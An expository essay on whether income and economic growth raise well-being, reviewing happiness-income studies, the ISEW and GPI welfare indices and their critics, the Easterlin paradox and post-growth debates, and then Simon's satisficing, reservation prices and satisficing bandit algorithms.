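The income curves compare different people, mostly at a single point in time. The least happy 15% of households on $60,000 are not the same households as the least happy 15% on $200,000, and nobody tracked the same households as their income rose from one level to the other. So neither a flat curve nor a rising one shows whether a raise would make an unhappy person happier.

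Personality may affect what people earn. *A bigger paycheck tends to come with personality changes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 11 long-running studies with up to 134,515 workers. Pay rises tended to come before small gains in emotional stability, but changes in personality also predicted later changes in pay. A calm temperament could therefore raise both income and happiness, so some of the link between them would remain even if money had no effect on happiness.

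In the smartphone data, people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the association between income and happiness. Killingsworth suggests that money gives people more control, but feeling in control may also help people earn more.

Lotteries avoid much of this problem because luck decides which ticket-holders become rich. Economists followed Swedish winners for up to two decades, and James (2026), in *We tend to think money can't buy lasting life satisfaction*, reports that large prizes led to a lasting rise in life satisfaction but had a much weaker effect on day-to-day mood. This is stronger evidence that money itself raises life satisfaction than any of the income curves provide. It also fits the old finding that money improves people's judgements of their lives more than their feelings.

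An average effect across all lottery winners doesn't show where the benefit ends. To find a threshold, researchers would need many winners who were already rich. Winners also don't have to work longer hours for a prize, as they might for a higher salary. Lottery studies therefore measure the effects of money separately from the effects of the work needed to earn it, while income surveys mix the two.

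That mixture makes a plateau hard to interpret, even if it is real. Kahneman and Deaton thought it likely that, above $75,000, some negative effects of a high income on average offset the pleasures people could buy. If so, more money would still bring benefits above that level, and the plateau wouldn't be a point of satiation. Someone who could avoid the drawbacks would be better off with more.

### One dataset, four answers

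The smartphone data have now been through four analyses, which differ mainly in how they treat the threshold.

| Analysis | Where the threshold came from | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killingsworth, 2021 | $80,000, to test the 2010 plateau | Average happiness rises equally fast on both sides |
| Killingsworth and colleagues, 2023 | $100,000, from the 2010 survey | Flat above it for the unhappiest 15–20% only |
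| Bennedsen, 2024 | Best fit, about $200,000 | Flat above it at every position examined |
| Arslan, 2024 | None assumed | No clear threshold |

The dataset has too few people with very high incomes to settle whether happiness levels off among them. Its 1.7 million reports come from 33,391 people, of whom about 3,000 had household incomes above $200,000 and only about 400 had more than $500,000. If happiness kept rising at the rate in the 2021 analysis, people in that top group would on average be about 0.1 of a standard deviation happier than those on around $250,000. With 400 people, chance alone typically moves the group's average by about 0.05 of a standard deviation. A real rise of this size would therefore fail a standard significance test roughly half the time, and happiness would appear to level off.

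More reports from the same people would barely help, because the data include too few high earners. Until a study recruits many more of them, the data can support a threshold of $100,000 for unhappy people, $200,000 for everyone, or no threshold at all, depending on the statistical model used.

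## Whether national growth can cost more than it brings

Surveys of income and happiness compare people within an economy, so they leave out most of the harm caused by growth of the whole economy. One household's extra $10,000 adds almost nothing to traffic, air pollution or climate change, but the same raise for every household can add a lot. The economist Herman Daly argued that beyond some size, the harm from further growth outweighs the benefits, and he called this "uneconomic growth".

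### Daly's argument

Daly took a rule that economists use for firms and applied it to nations. In United Nations University's *Three limits to growth*, he reasons that people meet their most important needs first, so each addition to production does less good than the last. They also give up the least important services of nature first, as far as they can identify them, so each addition does more harm. The best level of production is where marginal cost equals marginal benefit. Daly noted in a 1999 lecture that economists already call this the rule about when to stop.

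Daly called this turning point the economic limit. He distinguished it from a "futility limit", the point of satiation, and a "catastrophe limit", where one more step sets off something like runaway climate change. He thought the economic limit probably comes before catastrophe, but he wasn't sure, because people may unknowingly destroy a vital service of nature before a trivial one.

Daly argued that economists don't apply the rule to whole economies because they treat the economy as the whole, which can expand without displacing anything. He saw it as part of a finite natural world, so its growth uses up valuable forests, fisheries and a stable climate. In *A further critique of growth economics*, Daly (2013) adds that the enormous benefits of past growth don't show that further growth is worthwhile. Total net benefit peaks when growth stops being worthwhile, so a country at that point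 will have benefited greatly from its past growth.

One objection is that technology keeps raising the benefits of production and lowering its costs, which moves the limit further away. Daly replied that a needed invention may arrive too late, and that some inventions move the limit closer, as leaded petrol and ozone-destroying refrigerants did. Both points are fair, but they don't show that growth will reach the limit despite new technology. His argument shows that a turning point can exist, but we can only tell whether a country has passed it by measuring the costs and benefits.

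### How the indices work

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef thought existing measurements already supported his 1995 "threshold hypothesis", that growth improves the quality of life in every society up to some point, after which more growth may make it worse. His evidence came from studies using the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare (ISEW), which Daly and the theologian John Cobb had published in 1989. The Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) is a later version of the ISEW with slightly different components.

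Both indices are meant to separate the costs in GDP from the benefits. Paying people to clean up an oil spill raises GDP, while cooking a meal from your own garden adds nothing. Neumayer (2000), in *On the methodology of ISEW, GPI and related measures*, describes the usual calculation. Researchers start with household consumption spending and scale it down when incomes become more unequal. They add benefits that people don't buy, such as housework and the use of public roads. Then they subtract "defensive" spending, which only prevents or repairs harm, and the costs of pollution, the depletion of non-renewable resources and long-term environmental damage.

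With invented figures for one country, ten years apart, the calculation looks like this:

| Item | First year | Ten years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household consumption | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Inequality (base year = 100) | 110 | 120 |
| Consumption divided by inequality, × 100 | 909 | 1,000 |
| Housework and public roads | +320 | +320 |
| Defensive spending and pollution | −130 | −150 |
| Resource depletion | −120 | −180 |
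| Long-term environmental damage | −90 | −150 |
| Index | 889 | 840 |

Consumption has risen by 20%, but the index has fallen by about 5%. If inequality had stayed at 110, the index would have risen to 931. If depletion and long-term damage had stayed at their original levels, it would have risen to 960. So neither change alone would have lowered the index in this example, and a reader who saw only the final line couldn't tell whether the country had a problem with growth, inequality or fossil fuels.

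The inequality adjustment also depends on a judgement about how much inequality matters. The American GPI compares each year's inequality with that of 1968, the most equal year in the series, which leaves the judgement hidden. Neumayer prefers the economist Anthony Atkinson's index, which requires researchers to choose a number for society's aversion to inequality. That number plays the same role as η, the rate at which extra income loses value. Neumayer cites a best estimate of 0.8 for Britain, within a range of 0.7 to 1.5.

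### The evidence for a turning point

*Beyond GDP* (Kubiszewski, Costanza and colleagues, 2013) combined studies of the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) from 17 countries, home to 53% of the world's population. In its global estimate, as GDP per head grows from about $3,000 to $7,000 (in 2005 dollars), GPI per head rises almost in step with it. GPI per head peaks in 1978, then declines slowly while GDP per head keeps rising.

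The causes differed between countries. In the United States, rising inequality and growing environmental and social costs cancelled out the gains from consumption from about 1979. In Australia, much of the fall after the mid-1970s came from people moving from unpaid work into paid jobs. GDP rises when a family starts paying for childcare it used to provide itself, but the index also counts the loss of the unpaid care. China's index levelled off after 1997 as inequality, crime, pollution and resource depletion increased. Japan's kept rising, which Kubiszewski and colleagues attribute partly to its heavy imports of raw materials, because much of the environmental damage is counted in other countries.

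The global curve is much less reliable than the national ones. The 17 studies used different methods and covered different years, and several European ones ended around 1990. When China entered the data in 1970, the average GPI fell from $10,794 per head to $4,364 in one year. Kubiszewski and colleagues corrected for such jumps by scaling the GPI by the ratio of actual world GDP per head to GDP per head in their sample. This correction assumes that the missing countries, including all of Africa, had the same ratio of GPI to GDP as the countries in the sample.

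A single global series also can't separate the effect of income from the effect of time. World GDP per head was about $7,000 in 1978, so a peak in 1978 is also a peak at $7,000. If inequality began to rise in the late 1970s because governments changed their tax and labour policies, the graph would still appear to show an income threshold.

Lawn and Clarke (2010), in *The end of economic growth?*, reviewed Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI) studies of seven Asia-Pacific countries and found that recent growth had reduced welfare per head in five of them. They also argued that the threshold was arriving at ever lower incomes. According to Kubiszewski and colleagues, the GPI had started to fall at $15,000 to $20,000 per head in the rich countries Max-Neef studied, but at $7,500 in Thailand and $5,000 in China. Lawn and Clarke argue that countries that develop later are growing in a world already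 filled by other countries' growth, so each further increase does more damage. If so, growth might start to reduce welfare in a poor country long before its people are comfortable.

That could be right. But the countries' indices turned down within a few decades of each other, at very different incomes, and a cause tied to the date would produce the same pattern. One possible cause is the researchers' pricing of environmental damage, since they set some of their prices higher for later years.

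### Neumayer's criticism

Neumayer traced much of the downturn to two accounting choices. The first concerns fossil fuels. Several studies charged each barrel of oil, or its equivalent in other fuels, at the cost of replacing it with renewable energy. They put this at $75 in 1988 and assumed that it rose by 3% a year:

deduction in year t = barrels used × $75 × 1.03^(t − 1988).

A barrel burned in 1950 therefore costs about $24, and one burned in 1990 about $80. If a country's fuel use stays constant and its economy grows by less than 3% a year, the deduction grows faster than the economy. Neumayer saw no good reason for the cost per barrel to keep rising. Nobody needs to replace all fossil fuel immediately while decades of reserves remain, and he expected renewable energy to get cheaper with practice. Solar power has since become far cheaper, which supports his expectation.

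The second choice was to let climate damage accumulate. The American ISEW charged 50 cents for each barrel in the year people burned it, and again in every later year. The British study used £11.40 per tonne of carbon, which was already meant to cover all the damage the tonne would ever do, so charging it every year counts that damage repeatedly. At a discount rate of 5%, the repeated charges are worth £11.40/0.05, or £228 a tonne. Neumayer didn't call £228 absurd, given how uncertain the damage was, but he thought researchers who believed in such a figure should say so openly.

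The two choices have striking effects even in a country that burns exactly the same amount of fuel every year. In this illustration the economy grows by 2% a year, and each column starts at 100:

| Year | Size of economy | Fuel deduction, rising 3% a year | Accumulated climate deduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 146 | 175 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 216 | 317 | 4,000 |

These were also large items in the real accounts:

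| Study | Resource depletion, share of all deductions | Long-term damage, share of all deductions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 1990 | 37% | 33% |
| United Kingdom, 1996 | 31% | 23% |
| Sweden, 1992 | 21% | 30% |
| Netherlands, 1992 | 36% | 12% |

When Neumayer dropped the 3% increase and the accumulation, neither deduction produced a threshold. In the US and Britain, both deductions grew more slowly than the economy because each unit of output required less fuel. In Sweden and the Netherlands, they grew about as fast as the economy.

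Kubiszewski and colleagues argue that losses should accumulate from year to year because some are permanent, and that people today should therefore be compensated for everything earlier generations destroyed. I find this persuasive for a drained wetland, which would have kept filtering water every year.

 It doesn't rescue the British carbon charge, which already included the damage of every future year.

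Neumayer stopped short of refuting the threshold hypothesis. He found that the environmental items did not support it once he had corrected them, but that inequality and other items could still produce a threshold. He accepted that a climate charge that rises as carbon builds up in the air might also create one under plausible assumptions, although it didn't in the British figures. He also cited work by Mako Saito showing that in some studies the threshold remains after both corrections.

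### Later tests

Thirty years after Max-Neef's article, the economists Valenzuela-Rivera and Pastén (2025) went back to it with much more data. In *Max-Neef's 'Threshold Hypothesis'*, posted in May 2026, they conclude that nobody can really test the hypothesis as he defined it.

No set of observations could count against Max-Neef's threshold hypothesis as he worded it. He named no income at which the threshold must appear, and he said only that quality of life "may begin to deteriorate" beyond it. If a rich country's welfare is still rising, a supporter can reply that the country hasn't reached its threshold yet. If welfare keeps rising after some proposed threshold, the word "may" allows for that too.

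Valenzuela-Rivera and Pastén therefore proposed a weaker version that data could contradict. They tested it first with all the available ISEW figures and then with surveys of life satisfaction, and neither test supported a threshold. The life-satisfaction test avoids Neumayer's objections because it doesn't depend on the price assigned to a barrel of oil or a tonne of carbon. But people answering a survey today can't report damage that will fall on their grandchildren.

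They caution that the ISEW and GPI studies don't form a coherent set. Inconsistent methods can hide a real threshold as easily as create a false one, so the result doesn't support the hypothesis, but it doesn't disprove it either.

European researchers have tried to solve the consistency problem by applying one method everywhere. They calculate two versions of the ISEW. One covers the benefits and costs residents experience now, and the other adds costs that fall on the future or on other countries, such as climate change. Bleys and Van der Slycken (2024), in *Is Europe faring well with growth?*, used both for the 15 countries in the European Union before 2004. Between 1995 and 2018, GDP per head grew by 32.4%, while the two measures of welfare grew by 10.5% and 13.4%. Welfare in 2018 was less than 2% below its highest level, a gap they considered inconclusive for the group as a whole. In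 nine countries it was more than 5% below its peak, and they read this as a clear threshold.

That reading seems premature. Welfare stagnated after the 2008 financial crisis, and a country still recovering from a crisis can be below its peak even if growth did not cause the decline. A fall in welfare fits the hypothesis only if the economy was growing at the time.

Soupart and Bleys (2024), in *The Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare for the EU27 and beyond*, extended the broader measure to all 27 current members, from 1995 to 2020. They split the period at 2008 and treated a change of less than 10% in either part as stagnation. Welfare rose in both parts in eight countries, all in eastern Europe. It stagnated in both in seven, mostly in the west, including Germany and France. In another eight it rose and then stagnated, and in the other four it fell in at least one part. Over the whole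 period, welfare per head rose by 7% in Germany and by more than 700% in Romania, though from a very low base. The series ends in the first year of the pandemic, which cut consumption everywhere.

This is good evidence that growth brings less welfare in richer countries, but weak evidence that it does net harm there, because welfare still rose by 7% over 25 years.

### The Easterlin paradox

The dispute about happiness is older than the indices. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but average happiness in the United States had not risen since the 1940s, even though incomes had grown a great deal. This is called the Easterlin paradox because, if money makes people happier, average happiness should have risen with incomes.

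One explanation is that people care about their income relative to others'. Suppose a person's happiness is

h = a ln(own income) − b ln(average income),

where a and b are positive numbers. Doubling one person's income raises their happiness by a ln 2, or about 0.69a. Doubling everybody's raises it by only (a − b) ln 2. If b equals a, growth that lifts all incomes equally does nothing for happiness, even though each person is right to think that a raise of their own would help. As Daly put it, growth can't increase everyone's relative income, "because we cannot all be above average". People would then be in the position of the contestants in Tullock's model, each with a reason to try harder and all better off if nobody did.

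The economist Erzo Luttmer found some direct evidence for this in 2005. Among Americans with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. But relative income explains the whole paradox only if b is as large as a. If b is smaller, growth still has some effect.

Other economists doubt that the paradox exists. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that happiness rises with income about as much between countries as within them, with no sign of levelling off. They attributed Japan's apparently flat postwar happiness to changes in the survey questions, but agreed that Americans had not become happier. Easterlin replied that happiness and GDP move together through booms and recessions, but that the link disappears over periods of ten years or more.

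Long-run trends in happiness are hard to interpret either way, because the expected effect is small. In Killingsworth's smartphone data, a doubling of income is associated with a rise in happiness of about 0.08 standard deviations, and an economy growing by 2% a year takes 35 years to double. Even if relative income didn't matter, a generation of growth might raise average happiness by less than changing the wording of a survey question could.

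Claims that happiness stops rising once national income passes a threshold need similar care. Daly puts the threshold at about $20,000 per head, and Kubiszewski and colleagues put it at about $7,000. Kubiszewski and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Angus Deaton, but Deaton found that each doubling of national income went with almost one more point on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction, and that the relationship was if anything slightly stronger among rich countries.

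### Pritchett's evidence on basic goods

Some benefits of growth don't depend on relative income. A child who survives measles benefits just as much if the neighbours' children survive too. The development economist Lant Pritchett bases his case for growth mainly on benefits of this kind.

Pritchett and Lewis (2022), in *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, scored countries on 82 indicators of living conditions, health, education and the natural environment, from 1 for the worst country to 100 for the best. For deaths of children under five, Somalia scored 1, with 129 deaths per 1,000 births, and Finland scored 100, with 2. They then combined the indicators into general measures of "basics" and compared these with GDP per head.

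The correlation between a country's basics and the level that its GDP alone would predict was typically about 0.9. No country with a high GDP per head had poor basics, and none with a very low GDP had good ones, so Pritchett and Lewis call growth "empirically sufficient" and "empirically necessary". To check that the result didn't depend on a convenient choice of indicators, they built 100,000 indices with randomly chosen indicators and weights, and found that even the index least related to GDP had a strong relationship with it.

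In their own figures, the gains also shrink quickly. A 1% rise in GDP goes with a percentage gain in basics two to eight times as large in the second-poorest fifth of countries as in the second-richest fifth. Each doubling of GDP adds fewer points to the measure of basics than the one before. Pritchett (2024), in *The Case for Economic Growth as the Path to Better Human Wellbeing*, therefore says that growth matters more for basics at low and middle incomes than at high ones.

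A 1% rise in consumption goes with a larger percentage fall in child mortality as consumption increases, up to about $14,000 per person a year, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. Above that level, the percentage fall slowly gets smaller. But the same percentage fall saves far fewer children in rich countries, where child mortality is already low. A 10% reduction saves about 13 children per 1,000 births at Somalia's rate and 0.2 at Finland's.

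This flattening comes partly from the choice of what to measure. Pritchett and Lewis define basics as things whose use rises steeply with income among the poor and then levels off. Access to clean water, for example, can't rise above 100% of the population. Their data leave out happiness and any value nature has apart from its use to people, and can't show whether growth in a rich country brings other benefits, such as better cancer treatment or more interesting work. Comparing countries also can't fully isolate the effect of growth, because richer countries usually have more capable governments, which improve health and schooling too.

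Pritchett's evidence is a strong reason for poor countries to grow, but it has little bearing on whether Denmark should. In 1987 the poorest tenth of Danes had about $18 a day each, while the richest tenth of Vietnamese had less than $9. An argument about growth is likely to go wrong if it doesn't specify whether it concerns poor countries or rich ones.

### The dispute over post-growth policy

"Post-growth" research questions whether governments should aim for GDP growth at all, and prioritises well-being, equality and the environment. It has reached European policy debates. Cyprus Mail's *Beyond GDP* (2026) reports on the WISER research project, whose members regard growth as one of several conditions for a good life. Urban and Tekin (2026) propose that the EU attach social and environmental conditions to its industrial funding and pay for models of economic futures "beyond GDP".

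In *Modelling the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare*, Dallinger, Van Eynde and colleagues (2026) tested three such policies in a computer model of Spain: a carbon tax, income redistribution and shorter working hours. The ISEW rose over time in every scenario, and rose most when all three policies were combined. Shorter hours alone, however, left it lower than under current policy. This may be partly because their version of the index counts consumption and unpaid work as benefits, but not leisure. They concluded that the index also understates environmental costs, and that governments would do better to use separate minimum standards for social conditions and limits on environmental damage.

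The index used as evidence for the threshold hypothesis is a poor guide to post-growth policy because it counts lower consumption as a loss. Yet in the same model, taxing carbon and redistributing income mostly improved welfare without a cap on GDP.

Defenders of growth also have evidence from rich countries. Ryczkowski (2025), in *The Paradox of Growth and Welfare Disparities in the EU*, built a different welfare index for 25 EU countries and found that, among the advanced eurozone economies, the faster-growing ones had higher welfare. With so few countries, this could also mean that well-run states achieve both growth and welfare.

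The sharpest disagreement is about how much the world needs to produce. Kubiszewski and colleagues calculated that world GDP at the time, $67 trillion, could support 9.6 billion people at $7,000 each if it were shared equally, and they regard $7,000 as the level beyond which growth stops improving welfare. Pritchett's curve shows income becoming more effective at preventing child deaths past that level, up to roughly $14,000. The two figures use different price years, and one measures GDP while the other measures consumption, but those differences are too small to explain the gap. Equal sharing would help, because a country averaging $7,000 today contains many people with far less. Even so, a world that stopped growing at that average would give up some of the best-documented gains in development economics because of a threshold that later tests have failed to find.

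## When further searching is not worth its cost

A farmer with good trial data can roughly predict what the next kilogram of nitrogen will bring, but someone selling a house doesn't know what the next buyer will offer. Finding out costs money, perhaps another month of mortgage payments and another round of viewings. The seller would always prefer a higher price, but looking for one stops being worthwhile once the chance of beating the current offer is too small to justify the expense.

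### Simon's model of choice

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that a decision-maker knows every option, can work out what each would lead to, and picks the best. In his 1955 paper, Simon replaced this with a much less demanding procedure, in which the decision-maker treats all satisfactory outcomes as equally good, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that meets the aspiration level.

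The obvious objection is that a seller who would be satisfied with $15,000 would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied that the seller may never get to choose between them. Offers often arrive in sequence, and the seller has to answer the one at $16,000 before knowing whether a better one will follow. (Whether it can be rational to turn down $25,000 when both offers are on the table is a separate question.)

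The procedure saves a great deal of work. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but Simon needed to examine fewer than 100. The procedure also works without a common unit of value. Someone comparing jobs can require a certain salary, a tolerable climate and pleasant work, and accept the first job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a warmer winter is worth.

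In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a searcher who starts out too demanding will eventually accept something. A searcher who fails to find a satisfactory option can also look for new kinds of option, and Simon called searchers more persistent the more they relied on this. When Simon gave students and friends a business problem whose only options risked ruin for a chance of a large profit, many of them tried to invent a safer option.

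Moving aspiration levels don't always settle down. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, simulated organisations in which each manager searches for improvements to one part of a shared problem. As the parts became more interdependent, aspiration levels swung up and down, sometimes falling below zero, so managers would accept changes that made performance worse. The managers also searched more intensely, which Wall warns could destabilise the organisation.

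### The reservation price

Simon's procedure doesn't specify where to set the aspiration level. If the seller knows what range of offers to expect and what each one costs to obtain, the seller can calculate it exactly. This level is called the reservation price, and it is the lowest offer the seller should accept given the cost of looking further.

Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 200 (in thousands of dollars), and waiting for each one costs 2. A seller with an offer of R gains from another only if it is higher than R. The chance of that is (200 − R)/100, and a higher offer beats R by (200 − R)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more offer is the product of the two, and at the reservation price it equals the cost:

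(200 − R)²/200 = 2, so (200 − R)² = 400 and R = 180.

One offer in five is at least 180, so the seller waits for five offers on average and pays 10 for them. The average accepted offer is 190, which leaves 180 after costs. This equals the reservation price because turning down an offer puts the seller back at the start, so an offer is worth taking only if it is at least as good as starting again. If each offer costs 8, the same equation gives R = 160, and the seller waits for two and a half offers on average.

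Ferguson and Klass (2010), in *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, give the general rule for independent offers from the same distribution: accept the first offer above V, the level at which the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of getting it. If X is the next offer, that gain is the expected value of max(X − V, 0). *Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models*, from a text on stopping problems, proves that the same rule holds if the seller can return to earlier offers. The seller would never want to, because V stays the same and an offer rejected earlier would still be too low.

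Bad luck is no reason to lower the reservation price either, because in this model the seller already knows the range of offers and learns nothing from them. About one seller in nine will receive ten offers in a row below 180. They have spent 20 by then, but the next offer has the same prospects as the first, so they should still hold out for 180.

A deadline lowers the seller's acceptance price. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for each day when a house has to be sold by a certain date. It equals the price the seller can expect if the house is still unsold that evening, so he calculated backwards from the last day. With offers between 100 and 200 and no cost of waiting, the seller takes any offer on the last day and gets 150 on average. The day before, they should therefore accept 150 or more. This raises the price they can expect over those two days to 162.5, which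 is the acceptance price for the day before that.

The next table shows what happens if the seller with a cost of 2 per offer and no deadline holds out for the wrong price.

| Lowest offer accepted | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Left after search costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 2 | 175 | 171 |
| 160 | 2.5 | 180 | 175 |
| 170 | 3.3 | 185 | 178 |
| 180 | 5 | 190 | 180 |
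| 190 | 10 | 195 | 175 |
| 195 | 20 | 197.5 | 157.5 |

Small errors in the seller's minimum price lose little money, and setting it too low is safer than setting it too high. Setting it 20 too low costs as much as setting it 10 too high. The sale price alone is a misleading measure of the seller's strategy, because it keeps rising as the seller holds out for more, even after the extra waiting costs more than it brings in.

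### When the seller has the range wrong

Suppose the seller wrongly believes that offers go up to 250. The same calculation now gives

(250 − R)²/300 = 2, so R ≈ 225.5.

The seller expects to wait for about six offers, but no offer will exceed 200. A seller who sticks to this price will never sell the house, even though the calculation is correct and the cost of waiting is accurate.

The seller could notice the mistake from the offers. If they really went up to 250, the chance of ten in a row below 200 would be less than 2%. A seller who is unsure of the range therefore has good reason to lower the aspiration level after a run of low offers.

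Simon thought that real sellers start high and adjust as offers come in, without calculating probabilities. This can work quite well. If the mistaken seller starts at 225 and lowers the price by 5 after every rejected offer, the house sells after about 11 offers on average and leaves 164 after costs. Lowering it by 20 each time leaves 166. A seller who knew the true range would get 180, so not knowing it costs around a tenth of the value. But a seller who lowers the price by only 1 each time has to reject 26 offers before a sale is possible, and ends up with about 117.

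Another approach is to use the first few options only to learn what is available. In the "secretary problem", an employer sees candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and can only rank them against those already seen. The employer has the best chance of hiring the top candidate by rejecting roughly the first 37%, then taking the next one who is better than all of them. With 20 candidates, the employer rejects the first seven and hires the best one about 38% of the time. The 37% rule assumes that hiring the second-best candidate is as bad as hiring the worst. *Satisficing*, a research review by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), reports that an employer with a more ordinary aim, such as a high average quality of hire, should search for less time.

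### Satisficing as a form of optimising

The seller who accepts the first offer of 180 or more behaves as Simon described, but in another sense is also maximising. They would prefer 199 to 181, and they accept 181 only because holding out for 199 would cost more than it is likely to bring. Their aspiration level comes from their preferences, the cost of searching and the range of offers. Artinger and colleagues note that the best strategy in search problems often takes this satisficing form.

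We therefore can't tell from a single sale which kind of seller someone is, but we might from how they respond to a change in costs. A seller who has calculated the reservation price will lower it from 180 to 160 as soon as the cost of an offer rises from 2 to 8. One who has simply decided that 180 is a good price may not change it until offers are disappointing.

The economist George Stigler popularised the idea of calculating when to stop searching in 1961, using the example of someone buying a second-hand car. Simon complained in his 1978 Nobel lecture that Stigler had poured search theory "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". Simon's own 1955 appendix had done much the same, but he thought people seldom have the information the calculation requires. He saw the advantage of satisficing as being that people could actually do it. He allowed that, if aspiration levels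 adapt to experience, satisficing might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimising with search costs included.

### The cost of deciding how to decide

The reservation price is optimal only if working it out takes no money or effort. Suppose a surveyor would report the true range of offers for a fee of 3. A seller who would otherwise hold out for 170 gains less than 2 from learning that the right figure is 180, so the report isn't worth buying. A seller who would otherwise hold out for 195 gains 22.5 from the same report and should buy it. But the seller can't tell which case applies without already knowing the range. They could investigate whether the report is likely to be worth the fee, but that takes effort too, and they would first have to decide whether the investigation was worthwhile.

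Deciding how much effort to put into a decision also takes effort, which creates a regress. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whose argument Wall cites, argues that the stopping rule adds to the problem it is meant to solve. People are supposed to stop searching when it is no longer worth the time and effort, because their time and knowledge are limited. But applying that rule can take more time, knowledge and computation than the older theory required, since the searcher must now forecast the value of information they don't have.

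The economist Barton Lipman offered one theoretical response in 1991, arguing that all the levels of deciding can, under certain conditions, be combined into a single well-defined problem. This shows that the regress needn't make the idea of an optimal decision incoherent, but it doesn't help a seller in practice, because the combined problem would be harder to solve than the original one.

In practice, people stop the regress by using a rule they haven't calculated, such as lowering the price by 5 after every rejected offer. They can still judge the rule by its results, or copy one that has worked for others. Judging by the house figures, this is often good enough, because a wide range of rules give up little of the value. But they can't claim that their rule is the best one, and in unfamiliar situations they may have no results to judge it by.

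In his lecture, Simon describes the choice as one between finding the best solution to a simplified problem and finding a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one. The reservation price is a solution of the first kind, because it assumes that offers are independent and that the seller knows their range. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when people know the options and the probabilities, but can do better when they don't, or when the problem is too large to solve exactly.

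### Choosing again and again

People usually sell a house once, but a retailer sets prices every week, and each choice earns money as well as providing information. Mathematicians call this kind of repeated choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which pays a random reward with an unknown average.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the total by which the player's expected reward falls short of always choosing the best option. Satisficing regret counts only shortfalls from a threshold S. If the option chosen in round t has an average reward of μ, that round adds

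max(0, S − μ).

Suppose three options have average rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6. A player who picks the second option for 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100 by the usual measure but no satisficing regret. A player who picks the third has a usual regret of 400 and a satisficing regret of 200.

By the usual measure, the player can never entirely stop searching. As Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, explain, a policy that reliably maximises must keep trying each inferior option, at a rate that falls over time but never reaches zero. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an option is worse than the best one by Δ, the number of trials in a long run of T rounds is at least about

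(2σ²/Δ²) ln T.

With σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, a maximiser needs about 690 trials of an option that is worse by 0.1 and about 69,000 of one that is worse by 0.01. It therefore spends most of its trials telling apart options that are almost equally good.

A satisficing player can avoid this. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, give the example of an engineer who adjusts a cloud service until at least 99% of requests meet a time limit, and has no need to find the fastest possible settings. Their algorithm, SELECT, works in rounds:

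1. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while and picks one of the options tried as a candidate.
2. It tries the candidate a set number of times.
3. It then keeps using the candidate, but after each use recalculates a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of the candidate's average reward.
4. If the bound falls below the threshold, it drops the candidate and begins a new round.

If some option beats the threshold, the expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the learning process runs. A more modest threshold lowers this limit because the best option then beats the threshold by more.

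The continual checking in step 3 is essential. Suppose a player tests the options, settles on one and never checks it again, and there is a 1% chance that it falls short of the threshold by 0.2. The expected loss is then 0.002 a round, which adds up to 2,000 over a million rounds. So even when a good-enough option exists and nothing changes, the player has to keep monitoring the option in use, though they can stop looking for alternatives.

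A fixed limit on regret is no longer guaranteed if conditions can change. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) proves that a single change at an unknown time is enough to make the best achievable regret grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A player who knew when the change would come could start again at that point. Without that knowledge, the player must either react quickly, which leads to false alarms over a long run, or wait for stronger evidence, which means using a bad option for longer. The fixed limit is still achievable if at least one option is good enough throughout and no good-enough option ever stops being good enough.

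### When no option meets the threshold

Reverdy and colleagues point out that a player can never be satisfied if the threshold is above the average of the best option. Every choice then adds to satisficing regret, so the total grows in proportion to time even for a player who always picks the best option. The useful test in this case is whether the player finds the best option.

SELECT performs about as well as the ordinary learning algorithm it is built on. A simpler satisficing rule can do much worse. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a rule that gives each option i the value

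Iᵢ = ρᵢ(r̄ᵢ − S),

where ρᵢ is the share of past trials spent on the option and r̄ᵢ is its average reward so far. The player always picks the option with the highest value.

Suppose the player has tried option A 80 times out of 100, averaging 0.5, and option B the other 20 times, averaging 0.45. With a threshold of 0.4, A's value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B's is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the player stays with A. With a threshold of 0.6, the values are −0.08 and −0.03, so the player tries B, even though its average is lower. The rule therefore favours familiar options when at least one option is good enough, and less-tried ones when none is. Similarly, some foraging animals tend to prefer reliable food sources when they expect to get enough, and variable ones when they don't.

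When the threshold is out of reach, this exploration never ends. With two options whose rewards average 0.9 and 0.5 and a threshold of 1, each trial lowers the chosen option's value relative to the other's. The worse option falls short by five times as much, so the rule eventually uses the better one five times as often. It continues to waste a sixth of its trials long after there is enough evidence to show which option is better.

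Shinriki and colleagues simulated 1,000 problems with eight options each. To compare satisficing rules with a maximising one, they measured regret against the best option. With the threshold fixed at 1, regret grew linearly. They then let the player lower the threshold to a level based on the average of the best-looking option, which moved closer to that average as the evidence against the other options strengthened. This reduced regret below that of SAT-UCB+, a rival satisficing method.

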